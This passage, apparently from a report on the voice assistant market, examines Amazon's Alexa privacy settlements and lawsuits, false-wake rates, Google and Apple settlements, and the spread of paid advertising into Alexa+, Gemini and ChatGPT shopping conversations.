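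The technical reason is partly convincing. A small speaker can't run a large language model, and TechRadar suggests that the new assistant may use tone of voice as well as words. But the old option already relied on the cloud for everything after the transcript, so Amazon could have kept it for people who were happy to send only text. Umar Iqbal, the computer scientist who worked on the study of Alexa and advertising, told WashU that there were more privacy-friendly ways to add language models, and pointed to Apple's products, which are more selective about what they send to the cloud. Cost probably influenced the decision too, although Amazon didn't mention it. The company was trying to reduce its losses on devices, and keeping a separate speech recognition system for a tiny group of customers would have cost money.

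### What owners could do

Few owners had a good reason to switch brands over any one of these changes. Suppose a household with four Google speakers would pay $20 a year to have the group volume control back. Four Echo Dots at the usual price of $50 each would cost $200, so switching would take ten years to pay off, even if setting them up took no time. Amazon might also remove something the household liked in the meantime.

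This resembles the pattern Klemperer described for locked-in customers, though Amazon's and Google's motives only partly fit it. Google removed the volume control because of a legal ruling, and it dropped Assistant features while moving to a new product. Neither decision directly brought in money from the affected owners. Switching costs made these removals less risky because a company could expect most owners to keep their speakers, but those costs didn't cause the removals.

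Buyers also couldn't compare how long each company would keep a feature working. A shopper in 2021 could see a speaker's price and listen to its sound, but couldn't tell from the box whether the stopwatch would still work in three years. In Gabaix and Laibson's terms, a feature's lifespan is a hidden attribute. A rival could have tried to win customers by guaranteeing its main features for, say, five years. For Amazon or Google, such a promise would have been expensive just before they replaced much of the software behind their assistants.

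Owners could protest without replacing their speakers by using them less. Dave Limp, then the head of Amazon's devices business, said in 2019 that the company made money "when people actually use the device," so Amazon lost out when an owner stopped talking to Alexa, even if she kept her Echo. This may be why Amazon limited advertisements on the speakers, which, according to Kanebridge News, it did because they bothered users, even though it needed the revenue. Advertisements interrupt everyone who hears them, whereas removing an option that 0.03% of customers use gives few others a reason to use Alexa less.

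## From 2023: Penalties and lawsuits over voice recordings

People who delete an Alexa recording can't check whether Amazon has removed it from its servers, and neither can a rival company. But government agencies and people who sue can demand Amazon's internal records. From 2023, several cases over voice recordings ended in penalties, settlements or rulings, and some revealed facts that shoppers had no way to compare.

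### The government's case over children's recordings

On May 31, 2023, the U.S. Justice Department sued Amazon on behalf of the FTC, setting out its accusations in the *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023). Amazon had launched a children's version of the Echo Dot in May 2018, for about $70, with a subscription to games, stories and audiobooks. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles, which included their names, birth dates and genders.

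The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) and the FTC's rule under it let a company keep data from children under 13 only as long as it reasonably needs the data for the purpose it was collected for. They also let parents have the data deleted at any time. By default, Amazon kept a recording and a transcript of each request indefinitely, even if nobody had used the child's profile for years.

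Amazon said it kept the recordings to answer children's requests, let parents review them, and improve speech recognition. The Justice Department replied that answering a request takes only a few seconds, and that the other two purposes don't require keeping recordings forever. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, Tessa Gorman, the acting U.S. attorney in Seattle, said some parents might want to keep old recordings for sentimental reasons, but that this should be their choice.

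The complaint's most serious accusation is that until mid-2019, when users deleted a recording, Amazon deleted the audio but kept the transcript in other storage and continued to use it to improve its products. When a user selected "delete recording," the text disappeared from the screen along with the play button, which suggested that both the audio and the transcript were gone. In an earlier complaint to the FTC, advocates had shown a similar problem on video. A child told the speaker about her walnut allergy, and an adult later tried to delete everything she had said, but Alexa kept the information about the allergy, Courthouse News reported.

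Amazon also failed to delete some location data from the Alexa phone app. It discovered the problem in February 2018, recorded it as fixed that October, and found in April 2019 that it wasn't. It took corrective action in September 2019 but kept finding new failures until early 2022. Employees regularly used data from the affected storage to improve Alexa.

From August 2018 to September 2019, 30,000 Amazon employees could access users' voice recordings, and about half of them had no business need to. The Justice Department didn't say how many of the 30,000 opened a recording. This is separate from the human review that reporters revealed in 2019, which involved people whose job was to listen.

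### What the settlement required

Amazon agreed to settle but denied breaking the law. It said it had discussed its approach to COPPA with the FTC before launching the children's service, and that parents could delete recordings or choose not to save them. A federal judge approved the settlement on July 19, 2023, in the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2023). In the order, Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and no court has ruled on whether they were true.

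Amazon had to pay a $25 million penalty to the government, and parents received nothing. The order also requires Amazon to:

- delete the data in children's profiles that nobody has used for 18 months, unless a parent asks to keep it;
- delete recordings, their transcripts and location data when users ask;
- explain in its Alexa FAQs why it keeps voice data and how to delete it;
- run a privacy program for location data for 20 years.

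The order forbids Amazon from misleading people about how long it keeps voice and location data, who can access it, or how to delete it. An Amazon vice president must certify every year for ten years that the company is complying.

The default for everyone else stayed the same. The order doesn't set a time limit for keeping adults' recordings or recordings of children who still use their profiles, although COPPA still applies to the children's data. The 20-year privacy program doesn't cover voice recordings.

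Under the settlement order, Amazon can't use a recording it has deleted to build or improve a model, but it can keep using any model it has already built. The FTC had described the restriction more broadly, announcing that the settlement would stop Amazon from using the data to train its algorithms. If Amazon trains speech recognition on a child's recordings in January and a parent deletes them in March, Amazon can keep using the trained software. Retraining a model after every deletion would be very expensive, so some exception of this kind is hard to avoid. But this one also lets Amazon keep models trained on transcripts that users had already asked it to delete.

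The FTC's commissioners had voted 4–0 to refer the case to the Justice Department. Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya stressed in a statement joined by two colleagues that companies must lawfully collect the data they use to improve algorithms. "Machine learning is no excuse to break the law," he wrote, as quoted in EPIC's *FTC announces 25 million fine against Amazon for kids privacy violations*. Commissioner Christine Wilson wrote in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson* (2023) that she supported the case mainly because of the alleged COPPA violations.

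### Why Amazon might have kept children's speech

Children speak differently from adults, so software trained mostly on adults tends to understand them less well. Recordings of children are also harder to collect, because a company needs their parents' consent. The FTC argued that the Alexa recordings gave Amazon valuable training data and served its interest in developing new products.

Competition could have made this data more valuable. By the end of 2018, speakers understood nearly every question in Loup Ventures' tests, so there was little left to gain from recognizing ordinary adult speech better. A speaker that understood a five-year-old could still have won over families. But Amazon has kept recordings indefinitely by default since it launched the first Echo in 2014, two years before Google sold a speaker. So rivalry with Google can't explain Amazon's original choice, though it may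 have given Amazon a reason to keep that default.

Google's experience also suggests that Amazon didn't need to keep recordings by default to compete. Google's speakers understood questions just as well as Amazon's, even though Google stored audio only with users' permission. Many Android users may have given that permission without realizing it, however. The complaint cites no evidence that Amazon kept recordings because of Google or any other rival.

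Transcripts can help software work out what children want when they ask for something, though they can't teach it how children pronounce words. At the end of 2018, Alexa was still well behind Google at interpreting requests, so Amazon had a competitive reason to want transcripts.

However, Amazon had little reason to want the transcripts that people had tried to delete. Malkin and colleagues found in 2019 that very few speaker owners had ever deleted a recording, so these transcripts must have been a tiny part of Amazon's data. Poor engineering seems a more likely explanation for the failed deletions than a plan to gain an advantage, and the repeated failures with location data also suggest poor engineering. The commercial motive explains the default much better, because it applied to nearly everyone.

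### Garner v. Amazon

Alexa users had sued Amazon in June 2021, two years before the government did. In *Garner v. Amazon*, they accused the company of secretly recording private conversations when Alexa activated by mistake, and of misleading people about what it did with the recordings.

On July 7, 2025, Judge Robert Lasnik allowed people who had registered an Alexa device to sue Amazon as a class under Washington State's Consumer Protection Act. He reasoned that separate lawsuits by the millions of people allegedly harmed by the same conduct would overwhelm the courts, according to ConsumerAffairs. He did not let people who lived with a device registered by someone else sue as a class, because they had no way to work out how many times Alexa had recorded each of them without permission, according to MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025).

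Less than nine months later, Lasnik dismissed the consumer protection claim in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), dated March 31. Summary judgment lets a judge decide a claim without a trial if one side would lose even with the disputed evidence read in its favor. Lasnik therefore decided some points and assumed that the users were right about others.

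| What the users said Amazon did | How Lasnik treated it |
|---|---|
| Hid that false wakes happen | Decided for Amazon, which disclosed them during registration |
| Hid how often they happen | Decided for Amazon, which had made no misleading public statement about it |
| Hid that a recording includes audio from just before the wake word | Decided for Amazon, whose FAQs had explained this since 2014 |
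| Hid that it kept data indefinitely and used it to improve other services | Decided for Amazon, which disclosed both |
| Misled people about security, since hundreds of employees had access | Decided for Amazon, because the users identified no misleading statement |
| Failed to explain that it kept, reviewed and used recordings from false wakes | Assumed to be misleading for part of the period |
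| Failed to delete audio on request and kept the transcripts | Assumed to be true and misleading |

The ruling therefore doesn't clear Amazon of mishandling deletion requests. Lasnik didn't need to decide whether it had, because the users couldn't show that these practices had harmed them.

Under the Washington law, the people leading the lawsuit had to prove that they would have avoided their loss if Amazon hadn't misled them. None of them said they had tried to delete their recordings, so a broken promise to delete recordings had caused them no loss. Amazon also presented undisputed evidence that nobody had reviewed the recordings made when Alexa activated by mistake on their devices.

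The users' remaining argument was that Amazon had taken their valuable voice data without paying for it. Lasnik assumed this could count as a loss. But the users offered no evidence that they had read the statements they called misleading, so they couldn't show that more honest wording would have changed what they did. A similar gap had defeated part of *Gray v. Amazon*.

Reliance is hard to prove because few people read privacy policies or delete recordings. A customer who read Amazon's promise, relied on it and then tried to delete a recording would have a stronger case. The FTC can act against a misleading statement without finding a customer who relied on it.

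Lasnik let three people continue with individual claims under wiretapping laws. They lived with Alexa devices that someone else had registered, so they had never accepted Amazon's terms. He reasoned that a person who gives Alexa a command agrees to be recorded, but that a couple talking in the kitchen does not. Amazon argued that recordings from false wakes were unintentional, but Lasnik left that question for trial because Amazon had sold the devices knowing that about 1 in 100 recordings came from a false wake.

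One of the three, Lorlie Tesoriero, can sue under Washington law only over recordings made before the lawsuit began. By then she knew about false wakes, and Lasnik held that she had consented to them by continuing to live near the device and use it. That standard is demanding because her husband had bought the device and set it up, so she might have had to persuade him to unplug it to avoid giving consent.

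The users asked Lasnik on April 15, 2026, to reinstate the class claim, arguing that he had overlooked evidence about whether Amazon clearly disclosed false wakes. Amazon opposed the request on May 15, which was still the latest development listed in Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al* in mid-June.

### How often an Echo wakes by mistake

The Garner case also produced something that shoppers had lacked in 2019, an estimate of how often Amazon's speakers wake by mistake in people's homes. An Alexa device decides about 2.4 million times a month whether it has heard the wake word, or roughly once a second. It wakes wrongly in about one of every million decisions, so

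2,400,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 2.4 false wakes per device per month.

This agrees with the users' evidence of one to three false wakes a month. It also fits the estimate that 1% of recordings come from false wakes, if a device makes about eight recordings a day, or 240 a month. At 2.4 false wakes per device a month, a household with three devices could expect about 86 a year.

The users' evidence also put the total number of false wakes since Alexa's launch in the hundreds of millions, which seems too low. Amazon had sold well over 100 million Echo devices by 2023, and if 100 million were in use, they would produce 240 million false wakes in a month. The total may cover only some devices or years.

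At the highest rate Dubois and colleagues measured in their laboratory, a household that watches four hours of television a day would get about 114 false wakes a month, nearly 50 times Amazon's average. Both figures can be right, because the average includes nights, empty homes and quiet rooms. The average is also a poor guide to any particular home. Lasnik pointed out that someone named Alexa, or a family that drives a Lexus, could set off the speaker every day.

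Amazon described false wakes internally as "exceedingly rare" but chose not to call them "very rare" in public, because most people would eventually experience one. This helped Amazon in court, because the users suing it couldn't point to a false public claim. It also left shoppers without a figure for false wakes to compare with Google's.

### What Google and Apple paid

A lawsuit over Google Assistant began in July 2019, the month VRT published its report on leaked recordings. The plaintiffs said that Google's devices had recorded them when nobody had said "Hey Google" or pressed a button, and that Google had sent recordings to contractors without permission. Google denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $68 million, and Judge Beth Labson Freeman approved the settlement on October 13, 2026, according to *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026).

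About 1.49 million people filed claims. Buyers of Google devices should get roughly $18 to $56 each, and people whose conversations the assistant recorded by mistake about $2 to $10. The lawyers receive about $22.7 million plus $1 million in costs, which leaves an average of about $30 per claim before the cost of running the settlement. Google doesn't have to pay until the court enters a final judgment, which it had not done when Rijo's article appeared on October 19.

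Buyers get more than people who were actually recorded, which seems to reflect the strength of each group's legal position more than the harm to its privacy. Before the settlement, the court had allowed only the buyers to sue as a class, for breach of contract and unfair business practices. It had refused to certify a class of people with recordings from false wakes.

Apple settled a similar case over Siri for $95 million. Only 2.19 million of the 85.2 million eligible people filed claims, and payments averaged $8 per device, according to *Amazon Alexa Voice ID Biometric Open Class Action Certified in Illinois Settlement* (Levine, 2025). The payments were due to expire on June 7, 2026. Claimants received a reasonable sum only because 97% of eligible people didn't file. If everyone had, the settlement would have provided about $1.10 per person before legal fees.

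Apple paid more than Google even though it makes no money from advertising based on what people tell Siri. Settlement amounts depend on the number of users and the details of each case, so a larger settlement doesn't necessarily mean worse behavior. But Apple's case shows that a company can face an expensive privacy claim even if its business doesn't depend on collecting data.

### The Illinois voiceprint case

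The case with the most money at stake concerns Voice ID, which lets Alexa tell members of a household apart. A user enrolls by reading several phrases aloud in the Alexa app. Illinois law requires a company to give written notice and get written permission before it collects a voiceprint, a record of the features that identify someone's voice.

Amazon asked users on its enrollment screen to let it "create, use, improve, and store your Voice ID." According to Duane Morris' podcast *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the plaintiffs say this wasn't enough because the screen never mentioned a voiceprint or biometric data. They also accuse Amazon of profiting from the voiceprints and disclosing them without consent. Amazon denies the allegations, and the lawyers on the podcast expected it to argue that Voice ID doesn't create a voiceprint under the law.

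On November 6, 2025, a federal judge in Chicago certified a class of all people in Illinois for whom Amazon had created a voiceprint since June 27, 2014. Amazon's records show that about 1.18 million Alexa users with Illinois billing addresses had enrolled in Voice ID between 2017 and 2023. The law sets damages at $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. With one violation per person, the total would be:

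- $1.18 billion if Amazon was negligent;
- $5.9 billion if it acted recklessly or intentionally.

These are theoretical totals, and a settlement would probably be far smaller. But this case avoids much of the difficulty that defeated the Garner class. Because the law fixes the damages, users don't have to work out what their voice data was worth. All of them also went through essentially the same enrollment screen, so a court can decide for everyone at once whether its wording was adequate.

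Amazon asked an appeals court to review the class certification, but the court refused in March 2026. Mediation in February had failed, and the two sides scheduled another attempt for October 29, according to Levine (2025), in *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit*. The case had not settled by October 7.

### Did the law change what competition had not?

The penalties so far are tiny compared with the companies' revenue. The Justice Department put Amazon's annual revenue at more than $380 billion, a rate at which the company takes in $25 million, the amount of its penalty, in about 35 minutes. Google's parent company and Apple have revenues on a similar scale, so each of their settlements equals roughly two hours of revenue.

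A better way to judge whether a penalty deters a company is to compare it with what the company gained. Amazon's penalty was about $31 for each child with an Alexa profile, so keeping the recordings was profitable if they were worth more than that per child. There is no public figure for their value, but Amazon's devices business was losing an average of $5 billion a year, so the $25 million penalty equaled less than two days of losses. The Illinois case could change this comparison, since even the lower total would be 47 times the FTC penalty.

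The FTC's investigation may have mattered more than the penalty. In September 2019, two months after receiving the agency's first formal demand for information, Amazon began letting users delete recordings automatically after 3 or 18 months. According to the government, the transcript problem and the excessive employee access had also ended by then, almost four years before Amazon paid anything. But reporters had revealed human review of recordings that spring and summer, so it's unclear from the timing how much of this was due to the FTC. The failures to delete location data continued into 2022, despite the investigation.

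The deletion of inactive children's profiles is the change most clearly caused by the law. Amazon had kept this data for years while competing with Google, and the notice it had to post for parents describes the new policy as part of the settlement. Google and Apple, by contrast, had already changed their rules on human review in 2019, before their settlements. Those settlements compensated users for past conduct, although the threat of lawsuits may have made both companies more careful.

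Competition was unlikely to fix the deletion problem. Google had no way to know that Amazon's delete button left transcripts behind, so it couldn't have advertised the fact. Even a customer who compared privacy policies would have read Amazon's promise and believed it.

The 2023 order applies to any comparable successor to Alexa, which should include Alexa+, but its exception for existing models may matter more for an assistant that remembers conversations. The exception also covers information that software has inferred from a recording. For example, if an adult tells Alexa about a dinner, the software might infer that she likes Thai food. If she later deletes the recording, Amazon must delete the audio and transcript, but the order doesn't stop it from using that inference.

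## 2025–2026: Generative assistants, subscriptions and advertising in conversation

In February 2025 Amazon introduced Alexa+, a generative assistant that remembers what a household has told it. Google later began replacing Google Assistant on its speakers with Gemini for Home. Large language models made it easier to talk to both assistants in ordinary sentences. The models also gave Amazon a better place to sell advertising, because people often tell an assistant what they want to buy and why.

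### What the new assistants do and cost

Alexa+ keeps track of a conversation, so someone looking for a film on Fire TV can ask for a top-rated thriller and then for "something newer." It can also dim the lights or show who is at the door. In July 2026, Amazon expanded Alexa+'s smart home controls, connections to other companies' services and payment options, according to Wilmot's *Alexa+ just got a major free update* (2026). By October, Prime members could use Alexa+ on Echo speakers and screens, on tablets, in an app and on the web (Hively, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*, 2026).

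Amazon has included Alexa+ in Prime for all American members since February 4, 2026. It set the price for everyone else at $19.99 a month, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon eyes ads and subscriptions to monetize Alexa+*. In August it made Alexa+ free on compatible Fire TV devices in the United States even without Prime, though some functions still require Prime or a paid plan. *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+* (Rijo, 2026) also reports Amazon's claim that people talk to the new assistant on Fire TV nearly twice as much as they did to the old one. Amazon didn't say what period this covered. People may be talking more because they like Alexa+, or because they need more questions to find a film.

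Google's new assistant includes Gemini Live, a mode for longer conversations such as brainstorming, but only subscribers can use it (Diaz, 2026, *Got ideas?*).

In August, Google improved Gemini for Home's controls for Spotify, lighting and household announcements, but many users remained unhappy, according to *Google upgrades Gemini for Home with better Spotify, lighting and broadcast controls* (Morgan, 2026). At the end of October, *Gemini acting funny?* (Diaz, 2026) described the assistant as struggling and Google's latest update as a major repair. By late November, Google had sped up common smart home commands and fixed faults with follow-up commands and with stopping music, and *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026) noted that some users were warming to the assistant. Alexa's software changes also caused problems, and *4 Of The Weirdest Alexa Habits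 Users Have Encountered* (Trock, 2026) collected some of the odder results.

These accounts rest on reviewers' impressions and owners' complaints, so they can't show how often either assistant fails or which is more reliable. A test like Loup Ventures' would be more useful now than it was in 2018, because a language model's wrong answers can be fluent and plausible. Such errors are harder to notice than the faults Google fixed in November, which would have been obvious to any owner.

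### Competition from chatbots

Amazon and Google now also compete with OpenAI. In March 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT had about 900 million users and Google's Gemini app had 750 million a month, according to The Keyword's *Google Outlines AI Ads Strategy as Gemini Hits 750M Users*. By October the Gemini app had more than a billion users, Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. That figure counts users of the app, so it doesn't show how many people talk to Gemini on a speaker.

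Chatbots make it easier to get a second opinion. An Echo owner who doubts Alexa's answer can ask ChatGPT or Gemini on her phone for free and keep the Echo for her lights. Antitrust remedies in the United States and Europe should also make it easier to use Gemini's rivals on phones. Assistants also compete on shopping advice. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that about 2% of ChatGPT conversations in 2025 involved recommendations for products or services. Amazon and Google are better protected from competition in tasks that depend on the owner's lights, locks and routines, because a new assistant would have to work with all of them.

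Free chatbots also make it hard to charge for an assistant, which may be one reason Amazon gives Alexa+ to so many people. When competition pushes the visible price toward zero, a company has to earn money elsewhere, as Gabaix and Laibson's hotel did from parking and phone calls. OpenAI now shows advertisements below ChatGPT's answers on its Free and Go plans (Qiu and Mei, 2026, *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*). In August 2026 it extended them to 31 European markets.

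Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that advertising in longer conversations with Alexa+ could help people discover products and serve "as a lever to drive revenue," as The Keyword's *Amazon explores bringing ads to Alexa+ AI assistant* reports. Amazon sold $19.64 billion of advertising in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). At that rate, a 6% increase in advertising sales would add about as much revenue each year as the devices business lost in an average year between 2017 and 2021, although not all of that revenue would be profit.

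### The advertising formats in Alexa+

In August 2025 Amazon started putting Sponsored Products, the paid listings in its store, into shopping conversations with Alexa+. A customer who asked for a recommendation would get a mix of paid and unpaid suggestions, at first only on the Echo Show, according to Amazon's *Alexa+ tests product discovery through conversational AI* (2025). By June 2026 Amazon was describing a format called Alexa+ Conversational Ads, which can appear as audio or a still image when relevant to the conversation. Amazon's *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) gives the example of a customer who says "show me mirrorless cameras" and sees a sponsored camera among the results.

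Since October 2025, people who ask an Echo Show for something to watch, such as comedy movies, may see a sponsored tile, a picture advertising a video channel, beside the ordinary results (Amazon, 2025). In April 2026, Amazon opened the tiles to more advertisers, including those promoting films to rent or buy (*Prime Video Sponsored Tiles ads now available on Alexa+*, 2026). In June, it opened them to companies that manage their own advertising (*Self Service Sponsored Tiles ads now available on Alexa+*, 2026).

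The first position in Alexa's answer also seems to be getting more valuable. Amazon says Fire TV customers choose the assistant's top recommendation over 40% more often than they did with the old Alexa. As Rijo points out, Amazon didn't give the starting rate. If viewers used to take the top pick in 20 of 100 searches, for example, they would now take it in more than 28. The recommendations may have improved, or viewers may be seeing fewer alternatives.

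Sponsored prompts are short pieces of text about advertised products that appear in Amazon's store, in search results and on product pages. A shopper who clicks one gets an answer on the page or enters a conversation with the shopping assistant. Amazon calls this a "virtual product expert," though it draws partly on the seller's own material, including the product's page, the brand's page in the store and the advertising campaign, according to Amazon's *Sponsored Products prompts and Sponsored Brands prompts* (2026). Amazon began testing prompts in November 2025 and has charged advertisers for each click since March 25, 2026.

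Alexa+ Agentic Ads, introduced on June 23, 2026, let customers buy something without leaving the ad. The first advertisers were the pizza chain Papa Johns and three musicians selling concert tickets. Amazon's *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026) gives the example of a customer looking for dinner ideas who sees a Papa Johns ad on an Echo Show. Alexa remembers her favorite toppings from earlier conversations and asks if she wants a large pepperoni pizza. This makes ordering easier for her but leaves her less time to consider other pizzerias.

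Most companies can advertise through Alexa without deciding to, because Amazon automatically enrolls existing sponsored campaigns in Conversational Ads and sponsored prompts, and adds Alexa to new tile campaigns. A camera maker that set out to buy search ads may therefore have its products advertised in conversations with Alexa. Automatic enrollment gives Amazon a large supply of ads right away, which makes it more likely that one will suit a given request. Advertisers can pause a prompt, but Amazon's console lists only prompts that someone has already clicked.

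### A request for a camera

Suppose a woman says "show me mirrorless cameras" to an Echo Show in her kitchen. Payment can affect what she sees at several points.

| Moment | Can payment affect it? | Label | What she can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen is idle | Yes, companies buy space on it | "Sponsored" at the bottom | Swipe past an ad or hide it for 30 days |
| Alexa+ interprets her request | Amazon lists no ad format for this step | None | Rephrase the request |
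| Cameras appear | Yes, a sponsored camera can join the results | "Sponsored" on the screen | Turn off targeting by interest, but not the ads |
| She asks about the sponsored camera | Amazon doesn't explain | Amazon doesn't explain | Ask about another camera |
| She says "add it to my cart" | Yes, indirectly, through the cameras she saw | None | Remove the camera |

According to Amazon's *Alexa Home Screen*, the idle screen rotates full-screen advertisements with content such as weather and recipes when the user is more than four feet away, and shrinks the advertisement to a single card when the user comes closer.

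Amazon's *Manage Ads and Other Suggested Content on Your Echo Devices* tells Echo Show owners, "You can't turn off these ads." Even if an owner switches off interest-based advertising, a request about cameras reveals her interest in them, so a relevant ad doesn't require a profile.

A label on the screen doesn't help someone who isn't looking at it. Amazon also sells Conversational Ads as audio, and it doesn't explain in its description of the format how Alexa tells a listener that a suggestion is paid for. Cheris and colleagues found that in 2017 Alexa was already suggesting some sponsored products without saying they were sponsored.

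Qiu and Mei propose a way to measure how much payment changes an answer. For the same user and the same request, it is the difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(product appears, with the payment) − P(product appears, without it).

If Alexa+ shows a certain camera in response to 25% of identical requests while its maker is advertising and 10% while the maker is not, the effect of advertising is 15 percentage points. Users can't measure this because they can't switch the campaign off. A researcher could measure it by having a few sellers pause their campaigns and comparing the results.

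A label tells the user that a company has paid for a product to appear, but it wouldn't reveal subtler influence, such as an assistant describing one type of camera more favorably because its makers advertise more. Qiu and Mei reviewed six AI services in May 2026, including ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews but not Alexa+, and found that those with advertisements kept them visibly separate from the generated answers. They knew of no company that had publicly disclosed an open auction for placing sponsored content in the answer itself.

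### Alexa for Shopping and its recommendations

On May 13, 2026, Amazon combined Alexa+ and Rufus, the shopping chatbot it had launched in 2024, into Alexa for Shopping. Anyone in the United States with an Amazon account can use it for free in the shopping app, on the website or on an Echo Show, according to PPC Land (2026). Customers had to click an icon to use Rufus, but the new assistant answers some searches in the main search bar by default (Bloomberg, *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push*, 2026).

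Several of its features make it easier to compare offers. Customers can see a product's price over the past year, which helps them spot false discounts. They can ask for a side-by-side comparison, or tell the assistant to add sunscreen to the cart only if the price drops to $10 and they haven't bought any in two months. The assistant can also find products from other stores. By March 2026, these included over 100 million products from more than 400,000 merchants. Competition from chatbots that search the whole web would explain why Amazon helps customers buy elsewhere, but Amazon also gains by keeping the search on its own site.

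Since the merger, Amazon has also used what a customer tells Alexa on an Echo to recommend products in its store, and used her browsing and purchases there to tailor Alexa's answers at home. She can ask the assistant what information it has about her, including her family, pets and dietary needs. Asking is easier than finding a privacy menu, but the answer may not include everything Amazon has inferred.

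Before the merger, Amazon reported that customers who used Rufus while shopping were over 60% more likely to buy something on that visit. People who already intend to buy have more reason to ask questions, so the figure doesn't show how many purchases Rufus caused. Amazon also said that customers who told Rufus to buy a product when its price fell saved 20% on average. They had chosen a lower price in advance, so a saving was guaranteed whenever the purchase went through.

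The new assistant also narrows the choice, though less than the older Alexa, which usually named one product. PPC Land reports that Workflow Labs found Rufus reduced a page of about 50 results to roughly five named products. Which five it names matters a great deal if customers rarely look further.

One study has examined how the assistant chooses the products it recommends. In May and June 2026, Autopilotbrand.com asked Alexa for Shopping 1,963 questions such as "what is the best queen mattress?" and compared its 12,810 recommendations with the results of ordinary searches such as "queen mattress." According to Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon's AI Doesn't Read the Rankings*, 63.9% of the recommended products were outside the top ten unpaid results, and 40.9% didn't appear on the visible results page at all. Only 14.3% had a sponsored listing on that page. Of those, 83% also ranked there without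 payment, so only about 2.4% of all recommendations were for products that reached the page through advertising alone.

The study is good evidence that Amazon didn't simply sell the assistant's recommendations to companies that advertise on its search pages, because many more of the recommended products should then have had sponsored listings. It can't rule out a smaller advantage for advertisers, because it doesn't show how common sponsored listings were among the products Alexa could have chosen. For example, if 5% of suitable mattresses had sponsored listings, Alexa picked advertised mattresses nearly three times as often as expected by chance, but if 20% did, it picked them less often than expected.

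The study also can't show whether users were well served. A product from deep in the catalog may be an excellent match that few people have discovered, or a poor one. Unlike Dash and colleagues, Autopilotbrand didn't ask shoppers which products they would rather buy. The reported results don't show how often the assistant recommended Amazon's own brands, which Amazon could profit from without selling advertising.

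Autopilotbrand also has an interest in the result, because it sells help with getting AI assistants to recommend a company's products. That service is worth more if sellers believe that search rank and advertising no longer get their products recommended. Autopilotbrand used a single American account during the assistant's first weeks. Marketplace Pulse warns that Amazon's search results also once looked relatively free of advertising.

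### Google's plans, and advice from Gemini and ChatGPT

Google denied for months that it would put advertisements in the Gemini app. In December 2025 one of its vice presidents wrote that there were "no current plans" for them, according to PPC Land. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said much the same in January 2026. Then Nick Fox, a senior vice president, told WIRED that Google was "not ruling them out" (Search Engine Land, *Google leaves door open to ads in Gemini*). Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, confirmed in April that the company was open to ads, according to Android Authority's *Gemini’s clean chat interface may not stay ad-free for long* (2026). *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (Adegbola, 2026) reported that by December 7 Google was preparing to introduce the ads and planned to use people's conversations to identify when they wanted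 to buy something.

These plans concern the app. Google doesn't appear to sell anything like Alexa+ Conversational Ads on its speakers, so in late 2026 a household that didn't want paid suggestions in its conversations with a speaker had a reason to prefer Google. It is uncertain how long this will last. Google already places ads above and below AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, and within them in some markets. It has also been experimenting with ads in AI Mode, its chatbot-like version of search.

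Google has a financial reason to go further. Growth in its search revenue slowed for a second straight quarter in the fall of 2026, partly because AI Mode earned less, according to Southern's *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (2026). OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT also made it less risky for Google to follow, since fewer users could leave for a large, free rival that has no ads. Competition may therefore be spreading a practice that many users dislike. Anthropic, however, has promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of advertising, and the search company Perplexity says advertisers can't pay to appear in its related products.

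Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues audited shopping advice in September 2026. They took 117 requests for product recommendations that real people had written to chatbots, such as which phone to buy, and submitted each one three times to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search. They used Dutch internet connections and didn't log in.

| Answers that recommended a product | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
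|---|---|---|---|
| Stated a first-person preference ("my pick") | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Called a product "best" | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Average overlap between repeated answers | 18% | 29% | 42% |

The overlap is the number of products that two answers share, divided by the total number of distinct products across the two. If ChatGPT names ten cameras today and ten tomorrow, and three are the same, the overlap is 3/17, or about 18%. The true figures are somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different products.

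ChatGPT therefore sounded the most certain and was the least consistent. A user who hears "my pick" may reasonably assume that the chatbot would choose the same product again, but it often wouldn't. Some of that variation is harmless, since ten good cameras may suit a beginner about equally well. For the same question, ChatGPT and Gemini shared on average only 5.4% of their cited websites, so a second opinion brings in different information.

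This inconsistency makes paid influence harder to detect. If a chatbot recommends a Canon on Monday and a Sony on Tuesday, an advertising deal could be the reason, but so could ordinary variation. The audit didn't test for payment or assess whether the recommended products were good. It covered the chatbots' websites, not speakers, so its figures for Gemini may not apply to Gemini for Home.

### Do relevant advertisements help?

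Amazon argues that advertising in conversation helps shoppers discover products that suit them. A customer who says she needs a lamp for her child's room has revealed much more about what she wants than one who types "lamp." This argument has some force, because a new brand with an excellent camera may still rank low for lack of sales and reviews, and an advertisement can show it to someone who would like it. Google's Schindler similarly says that good advertisements can be "really helpful commercial information," as quoted in Android Central's *Google flips the script, reportedly considers putting ads in Gemini app*.

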